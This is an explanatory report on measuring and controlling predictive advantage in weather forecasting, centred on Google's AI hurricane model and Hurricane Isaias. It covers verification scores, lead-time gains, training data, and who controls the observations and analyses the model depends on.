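# Who controls the best forecast: how to measure a predictive advantage, what it gives its holder, and when it should be shared

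## What it means to hold the best forecast

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm on a scale of five. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the conventional models run by public weather agencies at first sent the storm farther west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while the model from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had the right stretch of coast from the start. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the conventional European and American models predicted it a day or more too late, according to preliminary figures from the weather company HurriLab in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026).

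A shared environment is a part of the world whose changes affect many actors at once, such as the weather, a river, an epidemic or a market. An actor has a predictive advantage when it can forecast a shared environment measurably better, or earlier, than the others who depend on it. The holder is the state, company or other body that has this advantage.

"Earlier" refers to lead time, the interval between the issue of a forecast and the event it concerns. A forecast issued on 6 October for a landfall on 9 October has a lead time of three days. "Better" refers to skill, which is accuracy relative to a stated reference forecast. The reference matters because high accuracy can be easy to achieve. In a desert, anyone who predicts a dry day every day will nearly always be right, but will show no skill relative to the local climate average.

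An advantage can be narrow. Google's model was ahead on the path of Isaias, but the National Hurricane Center (NHC), the American public body that forecasts hurricanes, did better on the storm's strength, its director Michael Brennan told Meszaros. The holder of the best forecast may also share it. Google shows its hurricane tracks on a website, and the NHC has used them in making its official forecasts since 2025. Isaias is a mild case because Google had already shared its forecast with the people who needed it most, though this leaves open whether it had to.

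### From an observation to an action

A forecast is the fourth link in a chain of six that hardly anyone controls in full: observations, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, a model, a forecast, a warning and an action.

Most of the observations come from satellites. Their instruments detect radiation, and meteorologists infer temperature and humidity from the wavelengths that different gases absorb and emit. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys take measurements on the spot, which also help to correct the biases of the satellite instruments. Space agencies fly the satellites. National weather services, the public bodies that observe, forecast and issue official warnings for a country, run many of the instruments on the ground. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which its mostly European member states run jointly, receives about 800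 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues.

Even 60 million readings leave gaps, and every reading has some error. Forecasters handle both problems with data assimilation, in which they take their latest short-range forecast as a first guess of the present and correct it with new observations. The more they trust the observations relative to the guess, the larger the correction. Suppose the first guess for a town is 20°C with an error variance of 4, the local thermometer reads 23°C with an error variance of 1, and the two errors are independent. The best estimate is then 4/(4+1), or four fifths, of the way from the guess to the reading, at 22.4°C. A real system corrects millions of values together in this way and keeps the result consistent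 with the laws of physics.

Meteorologists call that result the analysis, and forecast quality "crucially depends" on its accuracy, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation. Running the same assimilation system over past decades produces a reanalysis, which is a consistent reconstruction of past weather. Developers train AI weather models on it. Large public centres control this step. Stephen English, ECMWF's deputy director of research, says in Modigliani and colleagues' account that no national service could easily do the work alone every day.

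A model computes how the state in the analysis will change, and its output is a forecast. For decades, public centres with supercomputers did most of this work, but companies such as Google now do it too. Before the public hears a forecast, NHC forecasters compare several models, weigh them according to the storm, and make an official forecast from what Brennan calls a "blend of the best models".

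A warning is advice to act on a forecast, issued by a body with the authority to do so. During a hurricane, the National Hurricane Center publishes an update every six hours, and a model's predicted track can shift sharply between updates. If the official advice followed every shift, a town might begin an evacuation and call it off six hours later. So the forecasters keep some continuity between advisories. They also translate the track and wind speed into the hazards that people on the coast will face.

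The last step is acting on the forecast, which is up to whoever receives the warning. In October 1859 a storm around the British Isles killed about 800 people and sank 133 ships, including the steam clipper Royal Charter. Robert FitzRoy, who headed the young Meteorological Office, used charts to argue that his office could have tracked the storm and predicted its path, and the government let him try a warning service. He issued the first storm warning on 5 February 1861, using cones and drums on a staff at the harbour. The Met Office's *The Royal Charter Gale* recounts that sailors on the Tyne disregarded the warning, which was correct and had reached them, and many of them died. Seamen took later warnings more seriously and came to expect them. The office dropped the service after FitzRoy's death in 1865, amid doubts about its science, but restored it within two years after losses at sea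 and a public outcry.

### Physics-based models, AI weather models and ensembles

A physics-based model divides the air into a grid of boxes and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the contents of each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day in question. According to the Met Office, errors arise because the equations only approximate some physical processes and the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state is never exact. These models need a supercomputer, and agencies update them at most once a year. But meteorologists know what is in them and can look for the cause of a bad forecast.

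An AI weather model is a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, that developers train on decades of past weather until it can turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into a good estimate of its state some hours later. They do not write the laws of motion into it. These models run much faster than physics-based ones, and developers can improve them within months or even weeks. ECMWF has run one in daily operation since 25 February 2025, next to its physics-based system. Meteorologists dislike that nobody can say why these models produce a given forecast. "We like to know *why* you're getting the right answer," the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros. Many AI models are also unproven, and Google's record is not evidence that the others forecast well.

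An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, whose spread indicates uncertainty. Forecasters produce it by running a model many times, slightly varying the starting state or the model itself. Google's newest experimental hurricane ensemble has 64 members (Lowry, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). If 48 of the 64 tracks crossed the Florida Panhandle, a forecaster could put the chance of landfall there at about 75 per cent, provided that the ensemble's past percentages had matched how often the events occurred. People deciding whether to evacuate a hospital need that probability, which a single track cannot provide.

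The Isaias comparison ranked ensembles. Google's came first, followed by two public AI ensembles, one European and one American. The physics-based ensembles from the same public agencies were a distant third. Much of the gap on this storm was therefore between AI and physics-based models, and public agencies already had both, so the ranking only partly reflects a company's lead over the state. The figures are preliminary and cover one storm, though Google's model had also led the track forecasts earlier in the season.

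### Prediction, control and data

Predicting a shared environment is different from controlling it. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly called for studies of large-scale weather modification under one heading and of better forecasting under another. Google's forecast had no effect on Isaias. A better forecast lets the people who have it leave, board up, buy fuel or sell shares before their neighbours do. No reaction on the Gulf coast could have turned the hurricane, but in some shared environments prediction and control are harder to separate, because people's reactions affect what was forecast. A trader who buys gas on a private forecast of a cold spell pushes up the price of gas, and if enough people stay at home because of an epidemic forecast, the epidemic may be smaller than predicted.

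Having a better forecast is also different from having better data, though people tend to confuse them. Dance, of the University of Reading, points out that ECMWF's AI and physics-based systems both need the same kind of starting estimate, which comes from data assimilation. Yet for Isaias, the AI ensemble gave a much better track than the physics-based one. One centre runs both, so the advantage came from the model and can hardly be explained by better instruments.

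A forecasting advantage can also come from data. Researchers measure how much an instrument helps by making forecasts with and without its observations and comparing the results. Such tests showed that wind measurements from the European satellite Aeolus improved forecasts during the four years it flew. A state that had kept those measurements to itself could have had an advantage even with an ordinary model. Releasing the data lets others catch up when the advantage comes from data. If it comes from the model, others may already have the data, and the forecast itself or open weights would help them instead. Open weights are a trained model's parameters, released so that others can run the model themselves.

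### How weather forecasting became a public undertaking

Telegraph messages travel faster than storms, which gave forecasters their first real lead time. The American physicist Joseph Henry realised that storms in the United States generally move from west to east, and in 1847 he proposed warning observers farther east by telegraph, according to History of Information's *Joseph Henry Organizes Sending Weather Information by Telegraph*. By 1858 the Paris Observatory was exchanging regular reports with colleagues from Lisbon to St Petersburg.

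Such exchange needed common units and hours of observation. Delegates of 20 governments met in Vienna in 1873 and agreed to set up a permanent body, the International Meteorological Organization, although its statutes were not ready until 1879. Ivanov explains in *WMO Anniversaries* (2020) that it was a voluntary association of weather services and that states could ignore its standards. By the 1930s many meteorologists thought this arrangement was too weak. The organization's successor, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), was established on 23 March 1950 under a treaty between governments.

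Satellites then began to observe every country's weather, whether or not the country had its own satellite. At the request of the United Nations, the American meteorologist Harry Wexler and the Soviet meteorologist Viktor Bugaev helped to draft a plan so that, in Bugaev's words, "any country could receive meteorological information on any scale". The WMO adopted it in 1963 as the World Weather Watch, which links a global observing system, a telecommunication network and a set of forecasting centres (WMO, *The World Weather Watch at 50*, 2013). The historian Paul Edwards, in *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism*, sees this as a move from voluntary cooperation to something "quasi-obligatory", because once every service relies on the same infrastructure, none can easily leave.

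### The questions a case like Isaias raises

Google's model joined this arrangement as an improvement on the public models at one step, and it depended on others for the rest. Anyone judging such a case, whether an official, a forecaster, a company with the better model or a coastal resident, will first want to know whether the advantage is real, and for which quantity and lead time. If it is real, they will want to know what it depends on, how soon others will catch up and how much it is worth to the holder. They will also want to know whether anyone loses because the forecast reaches some people before others, or never reaches them, and whether the holder owes it to those people. Other questions are what the existing rules on weather data and cross-border warnings already require, and whether the answers change when the forecast concerns an epidemic and may harm the people who supply the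 data. If the holder should release something, it remains to decide whether that should be the data, the forecast or the model, who should receive it, and how long before the event.

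## How to tell whether one forecaster is ahead

Google's model predicted the path of Isaias better than the NHC did but was less accurate on the storm's strength, so any claim about who forecasts best must specify the quantity and the lead time. The next steps are to choose a reference, score all the forecasters on the same cases against what happened, and check whether the result holds in other regions and for rare events. The NHC does this every year for its own forecasts and for the models it consults. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the 2025 season.

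### The same cases and the same deadline

Each NHC forecast gives a storm's position and maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, NHC staff reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength, and call the result the best track. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, and the intensity error is the difference in maximum wind speed.

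A model that skipped the hardest storms would look better than it is. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore compare models only on cases that all of them forecast. Google's model was missing at the start of the 2025 season, so they left the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific out of every model's average.

The forecasters being compared must also meet the same deadline. At three o'clock Universal Time, the NHC issues the forecast that starts from noon conditions, but the main American global model does not finish its noon run until about four. The comparison therefore uses that model's previous run, shifted to start from the storm's actual noon position.

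An AI model must also be tested on weather from after its training data ends, because it may do well on weather it has already seen. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe Google's newest weather model in *WeatherNext 3*. They trained it on data ending in 2023 and tested it on 2024. The version now in daily use was trained on data up to 30 June 2026, so a good "forecast" of an earlier storm would be little evidence of its skill.

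The record used to score forecasts can favour one forecaster. According to Google, WeatherNext 3 reduces the error of rainfall probabilities by up to 50 per cent compared with physics-based models, measured against IMERG, a NASA satellite product. But Rasp and colleagues trained the model to predict IMERG, and the physics-based models had no such training, so part of the gain may come from learning IMERG's peculiarities. *TC-Next* (2026), a paper on a rival cyclone model, points to a similar problem with wind. The strongest wind on a model's grid is a different quantity from the one-minute sustained wind in the official record, so some of the measured error comes from the difference in definition.

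### Choosing the reference

Skill compares a forecaster's error with that of the reference:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ reference's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one no better than the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. For storm tracks, the NHC's reference is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. CLIPER5's average error three days ahead in the Atlantic in 2025 was 293.5 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 km). The NHC's was 81.4, which gives a skill of 1 − 81.4/293.5, or 72 per cent. Google's was 66.5, which gives a skill of 77 per cent. With the NHC's forecast as the reference, Google's skill is 18 per cent.

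Without a reference model for comparison, a hard season can look like bad forecasting. In one Atlantic season, the NHC's three-day intensity error was 45 per cent above its average for the previous five years. But the simple reference model's error had risen by 65 per cent, because an unusual number of storms strengthened very fast. The NHC's skill relative to that model therefore rose from 43 to 50 per cent.

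The choice of reference can also create or remove an advantage. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's announcement of its cyclone results, compares the model's intensity errors with those of HWRF, an American hurricane model. In the NHC's Atlantic figures for 2025, HWRF had a three-day intensity error of 18.9 knots and Google's model had one of 14.6, a skill of 23 per cent against HWRF. The NHC's official forecast also had an error of 14.6 knots, so the model's skill against that forecast is zero. The reference for judging whether a company is ahead of the public should be the best forecast the public can get.

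### Scoring probabilities

Distances and wind speeds work for a single best guess. For a probability, such as a 75 per cent chance of landfall, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose three storms approach a town and only the first hits it. A careful forecaster, who put the chances of a hit at 80, 20 and 10 per cent, scores (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.03. A forecaster who knows only that one storm in three hits the town says 33 per cent each time and scores 0.22. A third forecaster, who was certain that the first two storms would hit and the last would miss, scores (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33. That is worse than the forecaster who knew only the average,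 although two of the three calls were right. False certainty raises the score sharply, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

For a quantity such as wind speed, an ensemble gives a whole range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far that range lies from the value that occurred:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the wind will be x or less, y is the wind that occurred, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members, including each member paired with itself.

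Suppose two ensembles of two members each are centred on 100 knots, one with members at 90 and 110 and the other at 99 and 101. If the wind reaches 120 knots, the members of both miss by 20 on average. The wide ensemble scores 20 − 5 = 15 and the narrow one a worse 20 − 0.5 = 19.5, because the narrow one gave less sign that such a wind was possible. If the wind is exactly 100 knots, the narrow ensemble scores better, with 0.5 against 5. The score rewards confidence when the forecast is right and penalizes it when the forecast is wrong. The fair energy score, which HurriLab used for Isaias, applies the same idea to positions on a map and corrects for the advantage of larger ensembles.

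### Turning a smaller error into a longer lead time

Forecast errors grow with lead time, so a better model reaches any given error later. At 48 hours, the NHC's average track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 49.2 nautical miles. Google's model had an error of 41.4 at 48 hours and 50.8 at 60 hours. If the error grows evenly between those two points, it reached 49.2 at about 58 hours, so Google's forecast for 58 hours ahead was as good as the NHC's for 48. The general rule is

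gain in lead time ≈ difference in error ÷ growth of the better model's error per hour

which here is 7.8/0.78, or ten hours. The same calculation against the European Centre's physics-based model, whose 48-hour error was 65.2 nautical miles, gives 23 hours. One model can thus be a day ahead of one competitor and less than half a day ahead of another. The figures are approximate, because fewer storms last long enough to test a 60-hour forecast than a 48-hour one, and the two errors come from slightly different sets of cases.

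### The record of Google's cyclone model

Google DeepMind tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found an average gain of more than 24 hours in lead time over earlier models for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. Its three-day forecasts were as good as their two-day forecasts. The test compared it only with other models, and the NHC's human forecasters, who combine many models, are harder to beat. In 2025, Google's model and the NHC's forecasters predicted the same storms in real time.

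| Forecast in 2025 | Google | NHC | Simple reference | Google's error against NHC's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day (nautical miles) | 26.4 | 31.1 | 88.8 | 15% lower |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 293.5 | 18% lower |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 428.8 | 3% higher |
| Eastern Pacific track, 1 day | 27.5 | 27.3 | 71.6 | 1% higher |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 230.9 | 14% lower |
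| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 403.7 | 22% lower |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days (knots) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 31.0 | equal |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 3 days | 12.9 | 10.5 | 19.3 | 23% higher |

In the figures from Cangialosi and colleagues, Google's lead in the Atlantic disappeared by the fifth day of the forecast, while in the eastern Pacific it was largest on the fourth and fifth days. The long-range numbers rest on little evidence. The Atlantic five-day average comes from 59 forecasts for at most 11 storms, and forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together.

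The NHC was also using Google's model that year, so the table probably understates the model's lead over a forecaster who could not see it. The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, show how closely the NHC and the model were linked. Steering currents were weak and the models' forecasts varied widely, but four days before landfall the NHC forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica. Its predicted position was only 11 nautical miles off, according to slides from its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Google's model did as well or slightly better, and far better than any other single model. Google DeepMind credits it with helping the NHC predict Melissa's rapid strengthening.

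Lowry, using figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, reports that Google's track errors in 2026 were as much as 30 per cent below the NHC's at five days, up to 6 September. That average combines the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. Pacific storms probably account for much of it, because the year's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came in October. The Pacific is also where Google's five-day forecasts had done best in 2025. Isaias improved Google's standing in the Atlantic, but it is a poor guide to the usual gap because, as Lowry notes, the physics-based ensembles' track errors on that storm were more than double their five-year average.

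Several of the people who produced these numbers also co-authored Google's *Nature* paper on the model, including Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin, and HurriLab founder Wallace Hogsett. This overlap is no reason to reject the numbers, since others can recompute the errors from the forecasts and best tracks, but it does make an outside test more valuable.

A team at the University at Albany has carried one out. The study grew out of Brian Tang's graduate class and appeared in *Geophysical Research Letters*. It covers 385 tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026, according to *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Google's model beat NOAA's current hurricane models at every interval from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. The team also found that the model underestimates storms' peak strength,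 performs unevenly across oceans, and gives too narrow a range of possible outcomes.

Albany's test covers more storms and more oceans than any of the others. It supports a clear lead over the public hurricane models, but a result closer to parity with human forecasters than the 30 per cent figure from part of one season suggests.

### Strength, spread and sudden jumps

AI models in general tend to make storms too weak, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). The European Centre's AI model is an extreme case. In 2025 its tracks were about as good as Google's, but its intensity forecasts had negative skill, according to Lowry, which means simple climatology would have done better. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size when its developers applied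 it to 2025 storms. So far it works only on the single forecast, so forecasters still have to distrust the wind speeds from the Centre's AI ensemble. Even the Centre's physics-based model did worse than the simple reference forecast on eastern Pacific intensity at every lead time in 2025.

Rapid intensification, an increase in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, needs a score of its own because it is rare. It accounted for about 10 per cent of the NHC's Atlantic forecasts in 2025. A forecaster who never predicted it would have been right nine times out of ten and no use to anyone. The critical success index avoids this by ignoring the easy cases in which nothing happened and nobody said it would:

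critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster who catches six of ten episodes and raises five false alarms scores 6/15, or 0.4. One who never predicts an episode scores 0. For storms from 2023 to 2025 that intensified rapidly, the NHC's official forecasts scored higher on this index than the models Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. The Albany team found that Google's model was at least as reliable as the existing tools on such events and raised fewer false alarms.

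The narrow range that the Albany team noticed matters most to people at its edge. If an ensemble's tracks bunch too tightly, a county just outside the bunch gets too low a probability and may decide not to evacuate. Forecasters check for this by dividing the ensemble's spread by the error of its average forecast. A ratio near 1 means the spread is about right, and a lower ratio means it is too small. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) found a ratio of about 0.9 for storm tracks in an ensemble of 7,424 members, so the spread can still be slightly too small even in a very large ensemble.

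Physics-based ensembles are overconfident too. *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) found that errors in the American, British and European ensembles grow faster than their spread at long lead times. Their average errors six days ahead were between 684 and 768 km. AI models have an additional source of overconfidence. Rasp and colleagues explain that their model learns how much spread it needs from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. The researchers randomly switch off parts of the network during forecasts to widen the spread.

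A low average error can also hide large changes from one forecast to the next. Lowry writes that before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had much smaller track errors than any competitor, but at first its forecasts changed far more between updates than the NHC's. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, and it records how much each forecaster's prediction changes between updates. From 2023 to 2025, its official track forecasts for four and five days ahead were steadier than those of all the leading models in that comparison. A mayor who must order an evacuation once may be better served by a steadier forecast than by the most accurate one.

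### Contests on general events

Elections, wars and company results don't provide hundreds of similar cases a year, as weather does, so contests on such events combine many different questions and score the probabilities that people and programs give. AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, in September 2026. No AI had won the contest before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

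Finishing first in a large field is partly luck, so comparing groups is more informative. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that. Neither team has a demonstrable predictive advantage on these questions, although an average over many subjects could hide a lead in one of them.

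### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these rankings depend on forecasts that someone recorded before the event and let others see. Google DeepMind (2025) published an archive of its cyclone model's past forecasts when it opened its forecast website in June 2025. Researchers at Colorado State University had already judged the model at least as good as the best in operation, and one of them, Kate Musgrave, said they wanted to confirm this with live forecasts. Live forecasts are the stronger test because a developer can adjust a model until it does well on old storms. Public benchmarks such as *TCBench* (2026), which covers cyclone tracks and intensity worldwide, let other developers enter the same comparison.

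A trading firm with its own model of winter temperatures has no reason to do any of this, so Franklin's figures show only that Google's model is ahead of the other publicly available ones. A firm can't prove its skill by revealing a few successful forecasts, because anyone who makes enough forecasts will get some right. It could deposit every forecast, sealed and dated, with a third party that scores them later. Unless it does, only the firm can compare its forecasts with the public ones, and two firms with secret models cannot tell which of them is ahead.

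## What the advantage rests on and how long it can last

A predictive advantage lasts only as long as rivals lack something that its holder has. One can identify what they lack by asking who owns each part of the forecasting system, and who could withdraw it. The parts are live observations, historical training data, computing power, model design and skilled people. Google's cyclone model is a convenient example because Google has published most of the details.

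### How Google trains the model

Training starts with ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) used the years from 1979 to early 2018, with a snapshot of the global atmosphere every six hours, or about 57,000 in all. Each snapshot gives temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus surface values such as air pressure and sea temperature. The neural network receives two successive snapshots and predicts the next one twice, using different random numbers. The training program scores both predictions against ERA5, using the CRPS, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to improve the score. Training took about 575,000 such rounds, at first on a grid with points about 111 km apart and later on one with points 28 km apart.

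A 28 km grid is too coarse to show the strongest winds around a storm's eye. Google therefore trained the network on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well, from weather agencies around the world, to predict each storm's position, peak wind and size directly. The American records average wind speed over one minute and some others over ten, so the team fitted formulas to convert figures from China, India, Réunion and Australia to the American scale.

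In the last stages of training, ECMWF's daily analyses replace ERA5 because the model will start from them in real use. ERA5 draws on observations from a 12-hour window, while a daily analysis uses only those that arrived in time. The network is also trained on its own output for up to eight six-hour steps, since its early errors carry into later steps in a real forecast. Google DeepMind puts the atmospheric data at nearly 20 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

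### From one analysis to 1,000 scenarios

To make a forecast, the trained network takes the two latest analyses and computes the weather six hours later. It then computes the next six hours from that result, and reaches day 15 after 60 steps. At each step the program feeds in 32 new random numbers, which shift the result slightly, so every run takes a different course. Google also trained four separate networks, which each learned slightly different things. One 15-day run takes about a minute on one of Google's own AI chips. Using 256 chips, Google adds 240 runs on each network to the 64 in its regular ensemble, and keeps 1,000 of the resulting 1,024.

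A large ensemble helps with rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1 in 200 chance would be missing from 78 per cent of ensembles with 50 members, the size Google used in 2025. It would appear about five times among 1,000 members.

All these scenarios start from ECMWF's analysis, because the network cannot work from raw readings. If the analysis misplaces the winds that steer a storm, the random numbers will not correct the mistake. The analysis is also out of date by the time Google receives it. ECMWF makes one every six hours, waits for late observations and then needs time to compute it. According to Rasp and colleagues, the newest one is therefore always between 6 and 12 hours old.

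### Who could withdraw each part

| Part | What Google's cyclone model uses | Who controls it | Could they withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live observations | The satellite, balloon and ground readings behind each analysis | Space agencies, weather services, armed forces, a few companies | Yes, at short notice |
| Fresh analysis | ECMWF's, every six hours | ECMWF and its member states | Yes, for future forecasts |
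| Training data | ERA5, past ECMWF analyses, storm records | ECMWF and the agencies that track storms | Hardly, because many others have copies |
| Computing power | Up to 256 chips at a time | Google | Only Google |
| Model design | A network that Google developed | Google, which has published it | No |
| Skilled people | Google's researchers, with hurricane specialists from public bodies | The people themselves and their employers | Yes, they can leave or stop cooperating |

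An owner that stops supplying live data still cannot recall an archive that others have copied. By July 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich had copied about 100 petabytes of public NASA climate data to a Swiss supercomputer, according to Pakistan Today's *Swiss researchers copy Nasa data for AI training* (2026). They wanted to train AI forecasting models on the data and to preserve it in case of cuts to American science funding.

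Computing power is a lower barrier than it was when every global forecast needed a supercomputer. Google offers a small version of its model that runs on a single chip in a free online notebook, though with a coarser grid and less skill. Network size doesn't explain Google's lead either. Each network in WeatherNext 2, a close relative of the cyclone model, has 180 million parameters, while its competitor FourCastNet 3 has 711 million, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). Google's previous model, GenCast, had 57 million, but it needed 39 passes through the network to advance the forecast by 12 hours, while WeatherNext 2 needs two.

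That improvement came from design, where Google had the most to keep secret. In the review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a referee described the code that came with the first version as "high-level" code for using the model. The published supplement is much more detailed and lists the number of layers, the training stages and the learning rates.

Researchers working on rival forecasts have also worked together. Anna Allen of Cambridge, Stratis Markou, Tom Andersson and ECMWF's Matthew Chantry helped write a 2025 *Nature* paper on an AI system that forecasts from observations. A year later, Markou and Andersson co-wrote Google's cyclone paper, while Allen and Chantry worked with Maier-Gerber on the correction that repaired ECMWF's intensity forecasts.

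### The American military satellites

Live observations are the part of a predictive advantage that an owner can most easily cut off, and in 2025 the US Defense Department nearly did so. In late June, it announced that it would stop processing data from its weather satellites, according to NASA's *DMSP Data Discontinued by End of July 2025* (2025). The Space Force owns these satellites, and a Navy centre processes and distributes their measurements. They carry a microwave instrument, SSMIS, which lets forecasters see inside a hurricane, where clouds block the view of ordinary cameras. NOAA (2025) gave 31 July as the latest end date and described the termination as permanent. Forecasters had about five weeks to prepare as the busiest part of the hurricane season approached.

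The Navy first cited "a significant cybersecurity risk", the news site Context reported. A later statement quoted by Good Morning America (2025) said the programme no longer met the Navy's requirements for modern information technology.

It is hard to say how much damage the loss would have done. In its notice, NOAA described the military data as one dataset in "a robust suite" of forecasting tools and pointed to a microwave sounder on its own satellites. But according to Good Morning America, NOAA also said that other satellites could not yet replace the information. Both statements can be true, because hurricane forecasts would have continued, but forecasters would probably have seen inside each storm less often and been more likely to miss a sudden change.

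Scientists and forecasters protested, and at the end of July the Navy changed its mind (Hersher, 2025, *In reversal, Defense Department will continue providing crucial satellite weather data*). A spokesperson told Military Times that officials had found a way to modernise and still supply the data until the sensor failed or the programme ended in September 2026 (*In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026*). Congress had voted in 2015 to end the programme, so the reversal only postponed the loss of the data.

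NASA uses the same measurements in IMERG, the satellite rainfall record on which Google's WeatherNext 3 was trained. NASA's *SSMIS Data Collection to Continue into 2026* confirms that the shutdown would have affected IMERG. A Navy decision about computer security could therefore have weakened the training data for Google's weather model.

### State-run and company-run weather data

*Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026) helps explain why so many of these parts are in public hands. In the summers of 2025 and 2026, Martin and Lin interviewed 18 American meteorologists and forecasters from government, companies and universities, most of whom worked with AI models. They distinguish two ways of building up data. Under "state scale", national services combine local and national observations into one picture of the world's atmosphere. Under "entrepreneurial scale", internet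 companies use data from their users to improve the product, which attracts more users, who bring more data.

A weather app does not normally gather more weather data when more people open it, so its forecast does not improve. Somebody has to install instruments to collect more data, which can mean asking to put "a 60 foot concrete pole in your front yard", as one interviewee said.

Private firms have mostly measured conditions near the ground for particular customers. These readings do little to improve a global model because local terrain strongly affects the air near the surface and customers space their instruments unevenly. Road agencies, for example, put weather stations only where their roads had problems.

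Four American companies make the upper-air or worldwide observations that global models need. Climavision uses radar, WindBorne uses balloons and Tomorrow.io uses satellites. Spire uses radio occultation, which infers temperature and humidity from how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals. As computing became cheaper, all four tried to build their own forecasting models. They struggled to match the public models, which combined observations from hundreds of institutions. Customers also had little reason to pay, because NOAA "puts out a pretty damn good product for free", as one interviewee said. The companies instead sold their observations to NOAA and other national agencies. That limited their revenue, because "you basically have one customer per country", one chief executive said.

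AI could change this, because a company can now train a global model without a national agency's supercomputer and might use its private observations to make a forecast that nobody else has. The head of one AI weather start-up told Martin and Lin that data would soon matter more than better algorithms. Other interviewees had heard similar promises about aircraft measurements and radio occultation over the past three decades. The study reports the expectations of a small group, some of whom sell such products, and gives no example of a firm that has beaten the public forecasts in this way.

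If a firm succeeded, it would have a reason to stop selling to the agencies. Martin and Lin warn that observations sold on the open market cannot go straight into the public pool, and that the shared system could break into separate holdings. The public forecast would then lack data that the firm had.

### Models that read observations directly

An AI system that does without a public analysis has to work from raw observations. Some developers train one model to turn observations into an analysis, from which a forecasting model can start. WindBorne, the balloon company, has worked on this. Others predict future observations directly from past ones, as ECMWF does in an experimental model called AIFS-DOP. ECMWF, a public centre, is thus helping to develop a replacement for the analysis that others now rely on it to provide. Rasp and colleagues call the results promising, but most of these global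 models either are not yet in daily use or have coarser grids than the traditional systems.

Such models need archives of past observations, and much of that data is public too. The company Brightband has released more than 50 terabytes of NOAA and NASA observations in a form suited to AI, according to slides from a 2025 panel, WMO's *Data Requirements and Supporting Infrastructure*. On the same panel, Tomorrow.io presented its fleet of satellites that carry microwave sounders. A private fleet could fill a gap like the one the Navy nearly left, but the company would decide who received the data and at what price.

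WeatherNext 3, which Google launched on 3 September 2026, combines the two approaches. According to the technical paper by Rasp and colleagues, its inputs include ECMWF data and hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. Google's announcement, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), however, refers to "bypassing traditional modeling constraints".

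In the paper's example, the latest satellite images available at 14:00 Universal Time show the atmosphere at 13:00, but the latest ECMWF analysis is for 06:00. Google takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and adds the satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00. This lets it issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. For rain, the method gains two to three hours of lead time, which helps when a thunderstorm is forming but matters little four days before a hurricane.

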